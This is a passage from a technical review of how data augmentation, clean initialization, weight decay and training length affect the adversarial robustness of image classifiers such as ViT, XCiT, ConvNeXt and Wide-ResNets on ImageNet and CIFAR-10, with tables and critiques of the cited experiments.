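The two explanations imply different effects on clean accuracy. An over-regularized model should do worse on both unmodified and perturbed images, as XCiT-N12 did on the 100-class subset, where heavy augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and robust accuracy by four. For XCiT-S12 on the full dataset, removing heavy augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 points and raised robust accuracy by 9.42. With heavy augmentation, this model handled ordinary images about as well but did much worse against strong attacks, which looks more like the result of training against a weak attack. The first explanation may therefore fit the small model and the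 second the larger one, in which case the change found by the search was right, but partly for a different reason.

The evidence for the second explanation is still a correlation. Debenedetti and colleagues measured attack effectiveness on ordinary validation images, but training attacks are run on augmented images, some with mixed labels. They also did not run the most direct test, training with the standard recipe and a stronger attack. If weak attacks are the problem, a few more attack steps should recover much of the lost robustness.

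Heavy augmentation evidently does not always make one-step training fail, at least for a convolutional network that starts from trained weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* compares one-step and two-step training for a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, using heavy augmentation and clean initialization, and reports robust accuracy of 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two.

Ineffective one-step attacks could also have distorted the comparison between the recipes. For every run, Debenedetti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against FGSM, a one-step attack. Their own measurements show that, under the standard recipe, accuracy against one-step attacks is a poor guide to accuracy against strong ones, so this rule may have picked a checkpoint far less robust than the best one. Some of the 9.42 points could come from the selection rule, and selecting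 checkpoints with a ten-step attack would show how much.

### How much of the gain belongs to augmentation

The comparison across architectures changes ε warm-up, augmentation and weight decay together, so the 5.20 points on DeiT-S are the combined effect of all three. On XCiT-S12, warm-up and weight decay together contributed 3.66 points. If they contributed as much on DeiT-S, augmentation would account for only about 1.5 points.

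PoolFormer-M12 is the exception, because its training became extremely unstable with a weight decay of 0.5. Its weight decay stayed at 0.05, so only augmentation and warm-up changed. The gain was 0.64 points, which is about the size of the sampling error, since AutoAttack ran on 5,000 images. PoolFormer-M12 is the only architecture besides XCiT-S12 where weight decay cannot explain the result, and removing heavy augmentation did it no harm but had no clear benefit under the usual budget.

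ConvNeXt-T shows the sharpest contrast but is the least useful for estimating the size of the effect. Its run with heavy augmentation collapsed, so we don't know how robust a working run would have been.

Even for XCiT-S12, the order of the three changes affects how much of the 13.08-point total is attributed to each, though not the total itself. The stepwise table covers only four of the eight possible combinations. The 9.42-point effect of removing heavy augmentation was measured with warm-up on and low weight decay. Nobody ran basic augmentation without ε warm-up on the full dataset, so the finished recipe might not need the warm-up.

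Weight decay and augmentation probably interact. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* varied weight decay under heavy augmentation, again from clean initialization. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the robust accuracy of a ViT-S with a convolutional stem from 44.0% to 37.2%, and that of the ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. With basic augmentation, XCiT-S12 gained three points from the same value. Someone who adopted the light recipe's high weight decay but kept heavy augmentation could well end up with a worse model.

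The search also switched each augmentation on or off at fixed settings, without trying a milder RandAugment or a smaller share of CutMix. The only partial test on the full dataset was with Random Erasing, which lowered the score by 1.18 points despite having made no difference on the subset. CutMix lowered the score most in the small search, so the 9.42 points might come mostly from CutMix. If so, a recipe with mild RandAugment and no mixing would do about as well as the light one.

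Debenedetti and colleagues expected their findings to hold on the full dataset because more data should require the same amount of augmentation or less. But in Cubuk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the best augmentation strength rose with the amount of training data. It also rose with network width, so a search on a 3-million-parameter model is likely to favor light augmentation. The full ImageNet results resolve this concern for the choice between none and all four augmentations, but not for intermediate settings.

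### Stronger baselines with heavy augmentation

DeiT-S is the most useful test case because several groups trained it. Bai and colleagues and Debenedetti and colleagues both used heavy augmentation from the first epoch, but the first group's model collapsed, while the second group's trained normally and reached 32.70%. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the difference to their learning-rate warm-up, which lasted ten epochs instead of five. They did not test this, but if they are right, the combination of augmentation and schedule caused the collapse, and a gentler start would have prevented it.

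The 32.70% is also lower than the 35.50% that Bai and colleagues had already obtained with heavy augmentation by ramping it up. Against that result, the light recipe's lead on DeiT-S falls from 5.20 points to 2.40. Part of the remaining lead seems to come from the choice of test images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports an evaluation of the ramped model on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, where it scored 36.56%, and lists the light model at 37.88%. That lead of 1.3 points is small, given that the light model also had ten more epochs and ten times the weight decay.

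Models from *EasyRobust* give mixed evidence for removing heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues asked the toolkit's developers about their training methods, and report that the two Swin transformers, with 46.76% and 47.42% robust accuracy, were trained without heavy augmentation. They find this encouraging, although *EasyRobust* lists RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix in its general settings for vision transformers. Debenedetti and colleagues also report that the developers trained their ViT-S with the standard recipe. That model has the same architecture as DeiT-S, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* gives its robust accuracy as 39.24%, 1.4 points above the light DeiT-S.

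This comparison is unfair to the light recipe, because the *EasyRobust* model was trained with a three-step attack and possibly on a much longer schedule (300 epochs according to one source, 90 according to the other). But it rules out the strongest version of the case, that heavy augmentation keeps a small vision transformer from matching the light recipe's robustness. It also fits the idea that the standard recipe needs a better training attack more than it needs less augmentation.

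Debenedetti and colleagues started all their main runs from random weights. They attributed the weak results of Shao and colleagues to starting adversarial training from transformers that had already gone through standard training.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* tests the light recipe's augmentation from such a start, with 50 epochs of adversarial training. The ViT-S with a convolutional stem tied, reaching 43.6% robust accuracy with light augmentation and 44.0% with heavy. The ConvNeXt-T did clearly better with heavy augmentation, reaching 47.5% compared with 45.3% with light. The test used only the augmentation from the light recipe, with weight decay kept at 0.05 and no warm-up, so the complete recipe might have done better. In the same paper, training a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues.

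## The case for keeping heavy augmentation and changing the start and schedule

On the third view, heavy augmentation often fails in adversarial training because of how the run starts and how long it lasts. A network with random weights may not be able to learn from images that are both distorted and attacked, and a short run may end before the extra variety helps. If so, the remedy is a better start and more epochs. Bai and colleagues' ramp eased the start by strengthening the augmentation gradually. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein went further and replaced the random weights.

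### Four stages of one recipe

Clean initialization means starting adversarial training from a model that has already had standard training. Such a model has no robustness, but its loss on unmodified images is low, which Singh and colleagues found helped considerably early in training. They took most of their starting weights from the timm library, and used the published DeiT-S weights for ViT-S. All of these models were trained only on the ordinary ImageNet training set, so clean initialization added no images.

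The training attack was two steps of APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 4/255. The optimizer was AdamW, with a weight decay of 0.05 and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The baseline used random initial weights, random cropping and 50 epochs of training. Three changes followed in turn: clean initialization, all four heavy augmentations, and 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

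| Architecture | Random weights, cropping | + clean initialization | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% (64.0%) | 41.6% (69.4%) | 46.5% (71.0%) | 48.6% (72.4%) |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% (64.2%) | 42.2% (69.1%) | 47.5% (69.1%) | 49.5% (72.7%) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% (60.5%) | 38.9% (68.0%) | 38.5% (64.5%) | 44.2% (69.0%) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% (62.1%) | 41.8% (69.5%) | 42.1% (69.5%) | 45.9% (70.2%) |
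| ViT-S | 31.8% (61.5%) | 39.1% (66.8%) | 39.2% (65.2%) | 44.0% (69.2%) |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% (62.8%) | 44.3% (71.2%) | 44.0% (69.9%) | 48.1% (72.5%) |

Heavy augmentation immediately raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 4.9 points. It raised ViT-S's robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, well within the sampling error, and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points. It slightly lowered both measures for ViT-S with the convolutional stem.

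In these runs, the effect of heavy augmentation on robustness varied with the model's layout, and self-attention is probably not the reason for the difference. Isotropic ConvNeXt uses convolutions where ViT-S uses attention, yet heavy augmentation did not improve the robustness of either. Both use coarse 16 × 16 patches and a stack of identical layers that keep the same resolution throughout, whereas ConvNeXt-T starts from 4 × 4 patches and shrinks the image in stages.

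Heavy augmentation raised ViT-S's robust accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks, which were absent from its training, from 12.6% to 16.2%. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the changes to all pixels. With heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-T gained 4.9 points against the attack it had trained on but lost 4.3 points against unseen $\ell_2$ attacks.

### The missing 300-epoch run

Extending training to 300 epochs improved ViT-S by 4.8 points. Singh and colleagues argue that heavy augmentation makes the task harder, so isotropic architectures need longer training to benefit from it.

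Their experiments cannot show this, because they include no 300-epoch run with basic augmentation. The appendix compares augmentation levels only up to 50 epochs. Two starting points, two augmentation levels and two training lengths make eight combinations, and the table reports only four of them, in a single sequence of changes. If ViT-S with cropping alone also reached 44% in 300 epochs, the gain would not be due to heavy augmentation.

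There is decent reason to expect that training for 300 epochs with light augmentation would fall short. Rice and colleagues found severe robust overfitting on ImageNet, and a model that sees nearly the same images 300 times should overfit more than one that sees heavily varied images. This is still a prediction, and testing it would take as much compute as the run Singh and colleagues did.

The ConvNeXt result is better controlled, but it is smaller than it looks because the "basic" setting is cropping without horizontal flips or color jitter, which is weaker than the light recipe's augmentation. The paper also tested the light recipe's augmentation on two models, which shows how much flips and color jitter add.

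| 50 epochs, clean initialization | Cropping only | + flips and color jitter | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 42.2% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.3% | 43.6% | 44.0% |

On ConvNeXt-T, flips and color jitter account for 3.1 of the 5.3 points, which leaves 2.2 for the heavy augmentations.

### How much of the gain comes from the start

Clean initialization gave every isotropic model its largest gain in the table. With cropping as the only augmentation, it added 7.3 points to ViT-S and 9.9 to the version with the convolutional stem.

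Part of this gain reflects a weak baseline, which was trained from random weights for only 50 epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues had already reached 37.9% with the same architecture as ViT-S by training for 110 epochs with the light recipe. Clean initialization beats that result by 1.2 points, compared with 7.3 points over the 50-epoch baseline. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained, also from random weights, reached 44.4%, above the 41.6% that clean initialization gave with cropping alone. Singh and colleagues passed 44.4% only after adding heavy augmentation.

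Singh and colleagues measure training compute in forward and backward passes per image, which is the number of epochs times one more than the number of attack steps. Their 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T needed 50 × 3 = 150 passes and the light recipe needed 110 × 2 = 220, so theirs looks more robust and seems to need less compute. This count leaves out the standard training that produced the starting weights, which a skeptic might include. For DeiT-S, that training alone took 300 epochs, or 300 more passes.

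Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that computation, so the count is a fair guide to how much compute a user will need. It is a less fair test of whether the initialization matters. For ViT-S, the same 450 passes would be enough for 150 epochs of two-step adversarial training from random weights, and nobody has reported that run. The standard training also used heavy augmentation, so even the row with clean initialization and cropping includes some of the effect of heavy augmentation.

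Singh and colleagues found that starting from a better clean model, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, changed robust accuracy by only −0.4 to +0.2 points. Starting from an already robust model seems to help with larger perturbation budgets. Singh and colleagues took models trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them at 8/255 for only 25 epochs. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem then reached 29.6% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for the much larger XCiT-L12, which was trained at 8/255 from scratch with the light recipe.

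### The convolutional stem

A vision transformer's usual patch stem turns an image into a grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches in one step, while a convolutional stem reaches the same grid size in several. For ViT-S, Singh and colleagues used four convolutional layers, each followed by a normalization layer and a GELU. Each convolution halves the height and width, so the final grid has one position for every $2^4 = 16$ pixels along each side. Neighboring patches overlap in the convolutional stem, which restores some inductive bias.

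For ConvNeXt-T, which starts from 4 × 4 patches, two such layers are enough. The change adds 8.1% more computation to ViT-S and 2.9% to ConvNeXt-T, with hardly any extra parameters in either network.

With the full recipe, the stem raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points for ViT-S and 0.9 for ConvNeXt-T. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, which neither model had trained on, the gains were 12.9 and 10.4 points. Singh and colleagues say they do not know why the stem generalizes so well to other attacks.

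Extra training could have inflated the stem's benefit. No pretrained weights existed for the modified networks, so Singh and colleagues put a random stem in front of pretrained layers and gave the whole model another 100 epochs of standard training, which the plain ViT-S did not get. They skipped this step in their search over stem designs. There, a ViT-S whose random stem went straight into adversarial training reached 43.3%, compared with 39.2% for the patch stem and 44.0% for the new stem with the extra epochs. The stem itself therefore accounts for 4.1 of the 4.8 points gained.

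A ViT-S with a convolutional stem can therefore reach 48.1% while a plain ViT-S trained with the same settings reaches 44.0%. If a paper tested a new loss on the model with the convolutional stem but took its baseline from a table of plain ViT-S results, about four points of the apparent gain from the loss would come from the architecture.

### Weight decay after clean initialization

Singh and colleagues found that label smoothing values from 0 to 0.2 changed robustness by at most 0.2 points. Lowering weight decay from 0.05 to 0.005 also made almost no difference, but raising it to 0.5, the value that helped in the light recipe, badly hurt both models they tested. They write in the main text that varying either setting around its default had no effect on robustness, which is inaccurate for the higher weight decay.

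AdamW's weight decay may be one reason for the conflict. At each step, it shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With 1,392 images per batch, 50 epochs take about 46,000 steps, and the learning rate averages about 0.0005. Ignoring gradient updates, a rough calculation shows that a weight decay of 0.05 would shrink the starting weights to about a third of their size by the end of training, while a value of 0.5 would shrink them by a factor of roughly 100,000. The larger value would therefore erase the clean initialization, which a run from random weights doesn't have.

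This can't be the whole explanation. ConvNeXt-T with a weight decay of 0.5 ended at 27.5%, ten points below the same network trained from random weights with cropping alone, so something else did more harm in that run than losing the starting weights. Heavy augmentation is the most likely cause, since ConvNeXt fails when trained with it from random weights.

### Mo and colleagues on small datasets

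Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, recommended clean initialization before Singh and colleagues did. They worked with CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 8/255. Their standard run started from a model pretrained on ImageNet and used 40 epochs of ten-step PGD.

Without pretraining, their ViT-B barely fitted the training data, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on it. Pretraining raised robust accuracy on test images by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k was no better than pretraining on ImageNet, which agrees with the later result. But pretraining means something different here, because a model pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 has seen more than a million images that the baseline never saw. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of a better start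 from the effect of more data.

They also found that ViT-B and DeiT-S could not train at all without gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit (here 1).

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | With clipping | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.33% | 10.00% |
| DeiT-S | 47.26% | 10.00% |
| Swin-B | 45.28% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.19% | 49.02% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives ten percent accuracy. The gradients exploded in the first epochs, so this is another failure caused by a bad start to training. DeiT's original recipe has no gradient clipping, and a group that used it unchanged here would have concluded that adversarial training fails on transformers.

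Mo and colleagues prefer SGD to AdamW, contrary to the usual practice for transformers. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, their best SGD run reached 49.06% and their best AdamW run 46.76%. On Imagenette, the best runs reached 67.00% with SGD and 66.80% with AdamW, a difference of one image if the test set has 500, which seems likely from the scores. Their abstract calls SGD "necessary", but the support for this is weak because they tried only one learning rate and one weight decay for AdamW.

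In their experiments with heavy augmentation, CutMix and MixUp, alone or together, made ViT-B more robust on CIFAR-10, but RandAugment made it less robust. A comparison of two of their results tables, which seem to differ only in the use of CutMix and MixUp, suggests that the two together added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on Imagenette. In Debenedetti and colleagues' search on 100 ImageNet classes, CutMix was the most harmful of the four augmentations. The two searches used different networks, starting weights, attacks and datasets, so each result could be right for its own setting.

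### Weakening the attack at the start

Mo and colleagues then proposed two methods of their own, and both make the training attack weaker in the first epochs. *Attention random dropping* works on the gradient that the attack follows. An attention layer $A$ adds its output to its input $z$, so the gradient through it has two parts, one for the direct path and one for the attention:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(z + A(z)\right) = 1 + \frac{\partial A}{\partial z} \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1 + u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

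When $u$ is 0, the attack does not account for that attention layer and finds a weaker perturbation. The probability that $u$ is 0 falls over the first $n_w$ epochs, as $p = 1 - n/n_w$ in epoch $n$, and after that the attack is ordinary PGD. *Perturbation random masking* removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches at each attack step, and the share of patches chosen falls from 1 to 0 on the same schedule.

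On ViT-B, the two methods together raised robust accuracy from 49.06% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.00% to 69.60% on Imagenette. The largest gains were on ConViT, a transformer with a soft bias toward nearby patches. ConViT-B rose from 34.21% to 49.33% on CIFAR-10.

A baseline 15 points below that of a plain ViT-B of similar size looks like a failed training run, which the new methods mostly fixed. A simpler fix might have worked as well, such as ε warm-up, which also weakens the early attacks, but Mo and colleagues did not compare their methods with it. They also tried four values of $n_w$ for every combination of method and network, while the baseline kept its fixed settings. Both choices favor the new methods, although their tests on CIFAR-10 suggest the exact value of $n_w$ matters little.

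The same issue is easier to see on ImageNet, where they had compute for only ten epochs. Their methods raised ViT-B from 28.81% to 34.62% and Swin-B from 37.91% to 38.61%. With clean initialization, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs, Singh and colleagues got 50.02% from a plain ViT-B. The ViT-B baseline was 21 points below that result, so the 5.8-point gain over it is weak evidence about whether the methods would help in the longer run.

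Singh and colleagues warn that some of these conclusions, such as the one about training length, do not carry over to ImageNet and to other architectures. Mo and colleagues saw no benefit and possibly some harm from doubling training to 80 epochs, while every network in the ImageNet table improved with 300 epochs. Both findings may well be correct, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which a pretrained ViT-B can memorize much sooner than ImageNet. The preference for SGD does not seem to carry over either, as the strongest ImageNet transformers all used AdamW.

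### Heavy augmentation from random weights

Clean initialization should be optional if a long enough training run can compensate for poor initialization. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ViT-B from random weights for 300 epochs with MixUp, CutMix and timm's version of RandAugment (two operations at strength 9). They used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.3, along with stochastic depth, label smoothing of 0.1, a 20-epoch learning-rate warm-up and a two-step PGD attack at 4/255.

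The model reached 76.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack plus another attack. The previous best robust accuracy was 47.60%, from Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-L12. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that large models still benefit from strong augmentation under adversarial training.

The run shows that heavy augmentation can work from random weights without a ramp. It does not show a benefit, because there was no ViT-B trained with weak augmentation for comparison. Comparing the model with XCiT-L12 does not isolate the effect of augmentation either, since the two differ in architecture and by almost a factor of three in training epochs. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger network and the long schedule, with its gentler learning-rate warm-up, made heavy augmentation possible in this run.

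Attack strength may have mattered too. Rebuffi and colleagues mainly study a model trained on clean and adversarial images together, which switches between a clean mode and a robust mode by exchanging one input vector. With the same heavy augmentation, training this model with either of two one-step attacks gave the robust mode 0.00% robust accuracy, while training with two attack steps gave 49.87% and five gave 50.27%. The combined loss makes this a special case, but the result is a reason to be wary of pairing heavy augmentation with a one-step attack, as Bai and colleagues and Debenedetti and colleagues both did in their standard-recipe runs.

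Rebuffi and colleagues did not run this control, but Liu and colleagues did so on another transformer, Swin-S. They trained it from random weights with a three-step attack and developed their benchmark's recipe by adding one ingredient at a time.

| Swin-S | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| + RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| + MixUp | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| + label smoothing of 0.1 | 76.9% | 55.4% |
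| + averaging of the weights over training | 76.6% | 55.6% |

RandAugment and MixUp together added 6.2 points of robust accuracy and 2.5 points of clean accuracy. With 1,000 test images, the 1-point robust gain from RandAugment could be chance, but the 5.2-point gain from MixUp is very unlikely to be. This is the best direct evidence for the third view, and it comes from a transformer trained from random weights. The experiment did not test CutMix.

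The weight decay results again contradicted the light recipe. Liu and colleagues got 55.4% with no weight decay, 54.4% at 0.05 and 53.7% at 0.1. They think augmentation and a modern architecture already prevent overfitting, so more weight decay only limits what the model can learn.

They also tested different starting weights. Swin-B reached 57.3% robust accuracy from random weights and 57.4% from ImageNet-21k weights, but the pretrained model was about as robust after 100 epochs as the other was at the end. Pretraining therefore saved time but barely changed the result of a long run. Some pretrained weights lowered robustness. Weights from SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, gave 55.9%. On ViT-B, starting from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

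That 49.7% is also about four points below Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B, which scores 53.5% on the RobustBench images. Both models began from random weights and trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, and Liu and colleagues used the stronger training attack. The known differences include CutMix and a weight decay of 0.3, which only Rebuffi and colleagues used. A recipe tuned on Swin may also not suit ViT-B.

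## What decides whether augmentation helps adversarial training

Heavy augmentation lowered XCiT-S12's robust accuracy by nine points in one set of ImageNet experiments, while RandAugment and MixUp raised Swin-S's by six in another. The networks, training attacks and schedules all differed, so these results alone cannot show why the effects were opposite. Three explanations could account for them, and each leads to different predictions about the effect of a larger dataset, a larger model or a longer training run. Experiments on small images, which take little enough compute to repeat many times, test some of these predictions.

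### Three explanations

Augmentation may fail to help because the network lacks the capacity to fit images that are both augmented and attacked. It then underfits, with low accuracy even on its training images. If so, a larger network should tolerate more augmentation, but more data should not help a network that cannot fit the data it already has.

Poor optimization early in training could also cause the harm. In this case, the network is able to fit the images, but starting from random weights with a full-strength attack disrupts the first epochs. Starting from weights trained on clean images, or increasing the attack strength gradually, should then remove the harm, while extra data or a larger network should make little difference.

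Robust overfitting would explain why augmentation helps, but not why it hurts. With augmentation, a network rarely trains on the same image twice, so it is harder for it to memorize the training set. Augmentation should therefore help most where memorizing is easiest, which is in large models, long training runs and small datasets.

| Explanation | More data | Larger model | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
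| Too little capacity | harm remains | harm shrinks | harm mostly remains |
| Poor early optimization | harm remains | little change | harm remains after a collapse, shrinks after a slow start |
| Robust overfitting | benefit shrinks | benefit grows | benefit grows |

All three explanations can be true at once. The capacity and robust overfitting explanations both predict that larger models gain more from augmentation, so comparing model sizes cannot separate them, but varying the amount of data can. Comparing a run's best checkpoint with its last one also helps, because the drop in robust accuracy between them directly measures robust overfitting.

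### Why early experiments found no benefit

By 2021 several groups, including Rice and colleagues and a group led by Gowal, had tried augmentation beyond random cropping in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that it did not help. That year Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues explained these failures in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. MixUp and CutMix reduced robust overfitting but did not raise the accuracy of the best checkpoint. Keeping the best checkpoint already avoided most of the damage from overfitting, so reducing overfitting through augmentation had little further benefit.

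Their remedy was weight averaging. Alongside the weights $\theta$ that training updates, they kept a running average $\bar\theta$ and tested that instead:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta, \qquad \tau = 0.999.$$

The average behaves somewhat like an ensemble of recent checkpoints, so it gains most when the checkpoints are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes the later checkpoints worse when cropping is the only augmentation, but with CutMix they stay good and differ a lot. On 10,000 test images, each of three checkpoints from one CutMix run made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

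Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with TRADES and a budget of 8/255. They ran each setting twice and used 1,024 held-out images to choose the checkpoint and the better run. For the final test, they combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with a third attack.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging |
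|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

The 52.5% is inferred from another of their results, in which two CutMix models together reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one alone. On these figures, averaging adds less than a point with cropping and about five with CutMix. The earlier groups, who tested without averaging, were therefore right that CutMix is no better than cropping in that setup.

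The 3.06-point gap between CutMix and cropping is much larger than the variation between runs. Over ten runs each, the standard deviation was 0.24 points for CutMix and 0.39 for cropping.

They repeated the comparison on networks of different sizes, always with averaging. The last two columns show the change from cropping to CutMix.

| Network | Robust accuracy, cropping | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
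|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | +1.76 | −2.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | +2.28 | −1.33 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 | +1.77 |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | +2.96 | +1.29 |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | +3.56 | +2.00 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 | +1.23 |

CutMix lowers the clean accuracy of the two ResNets and raises that of the Wide-ResNets, which is consistent with the smaller networks lacking capacity. But the benefit of extra capacity levels off, as CutMix helps WRN-70-16 no more than it helps WRN-28-10, even though WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many parameters.

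The kind of distortion matters as well as the amount. CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide in images 32 pixels wide. MixUp worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, where most blends look almost like the original image, but even then it added only about a point. At $\alpha = 1.4$, it did worse than cropping.

Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys the fine local detail that a robust network needs, whereas pasting preserves it within each patch. Posterize, one of RandAugment's operations, also lowered robustness. None of the three explanations covers this result, which is a reason to be careful with claims about "heavy augmentation" as a whole. The ranking also doesn't seem to hold for XCiT-N12 on ImageNet classes, where CutMix did the most harm.

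### Augmentation without weight averaging

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, got a benefit without averaging by choosing the augmentation more carefully. They distinguished how hard an augmentation is from how diverse it is, and measured hardness as

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{R(M, D)}{R(M, D')}.$$

Here $M$ is a network adversarially trained without augmentation, $D$ is the ordinary test set, $D'$ is that set after augmentation, and $R$ is robust accuracy. The paper's $M$ had a robust accuracy of 46.93% on $D$. A rotation that lowers this to 15% has a hardness of about 3.1.

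The first experiment applied 12 image operations, most at seven levels of hardness, while training WRN-34-1, a very narrow Wide-ResNet, on CIFAR-10. As hardness rose, most operations steadily reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy. In a second experiment, which stacked several augmentations, robust accuracy eventually fell too, even though overfitting continued to shrink. Since overfitting can't have caused that fall, the cause is probably underfitting.

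Diversity had no such limit in their tests. When they held hardness constant and drew from a pool of up to ten operations instead of one, the final model had less robust overfitting and higher clean and robust accuracy. Varying the position of a crop or an erased square had the same effect.

On this basis they designed IDBH, a scheme that flips the image, crops it and shifts the crop to a random position, changes its color or shape, and sometimes erases a rectangle. They tuned its strength separately for WRN-34-1 and the larger PreActResNet-18. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints, averaged over three runs that did not use weight averaging. The AutoAugment row includes flips, crops and Cutout, which blanks out a square.

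| Augmentation | WRN-34-1: best / last | PreActResNet-18: best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 45.11% / 43.84% | 48.21% / 42.46% |
| AutoAugment | 42.62% / 43.28% | 49.15% / 48.71% |
| IDBH | 46.15% / 45.65% | 50.74% / 49.99% |

AutoAugment lowered the narrow network's best robust accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the larger network's by 0.9. With flips and crops alone, the larger network lost 5.7 points to overfitting by the end of training, while the narrow one lost only 1.3. The narrow network therefore had less overfitting to reduce and less spare capacity. The best settings also varied by network, with the ideal Cutout square 8 pixels wide for WRN-34-1 and 20 for PreActResNet-18.

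IDBH had an advantage in this comparison because Li and Spratling searched a space of 80 schedules for it, while AutoAugment kept its published settings. But when they reused the PreActResNet-18 schedule on WRN-34-10 without a new search, the best robust accuracy still rose from 53.42% to 55.83%. They seem to have chosen the best checkpoints on test images, which inflates those figures slightly. The last checkpoints avoid this problem, and on PreActResNet-18 the last IDBH checkpoint still scores 1.8 points higher than the best checkpoint trained with flips and crops.

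Li and Spratling also looked into why earlier papers disagreed about AutoAugment. One paper had reported a large gain in robustness, but measured it with PGD. Under AutoAttack, the last PreActResNet-18 checkpoint trained with AutoAugment was only half a point better than the best checkpoint trained with flips and crops. On WRN-34-1, the checkpoint that scored best under PGD was even less robust under AutoAttack than the last one. They suspect the name also caused confusion, since some papers seem to have used "AutoAugment" for the color and shape operations alone and others for the whole package with Cutout.

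### More data instead of more augmentation

If augmentation works by reducing robust overfitting, extra real images should reduce it too. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images plus 500,000 more with machine-made labels, robust overfitting disappeared. Weight averaging still raised robust accuracy, as it had with CutMix.

The clearest data experiment on transformers is in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They used TRADES at 8/255 with 2 × 2 pixel patches, and varied the share of generated images in runs of 1,000 epochs.

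| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 40 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The training speed Wu and colleagues report suggests that an epoch is about 50,000 images, so the model trained only on real images saw each one 1,000 times, while the model trained only on generated images saw each about once. A gain of 17 points is what we would expect from robust overfitting, but it is hard to interpret for two reasons. Generated images contain new objects and scenes, which augmentation cannot supply. Wu and colleagues also tested the last checkpoint of every run, and by then the model trained only on real images may have been much less robust than at its best checkpoint. Testing that checkpoint instead would probably have narrowed the gap.

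With plenty of generated data, ViT-B's robust accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising with longer training, from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000. Mo and colleagues, who used only real CIFAR-10 images, had seen no benefit from training for 80 epochs instead of 40. The two studies also differ in starting weights and optimizer, but the contrast is consistent with robust overfitting.

Extra data did not make up for poor optimization. When Wu and colleagues replaced their usual optimizer, Lion, with SGD at a learning rate that suited Wide-ResNets, ViT-B's clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 75.06%. They list no robust accuracy for the SGD run. WRN-28-10 did equally well with either optimizer. This agrees with the prediction that poor optimization persists regardless of the amount of data, although there is no evidence that the problem began in the first epochs.

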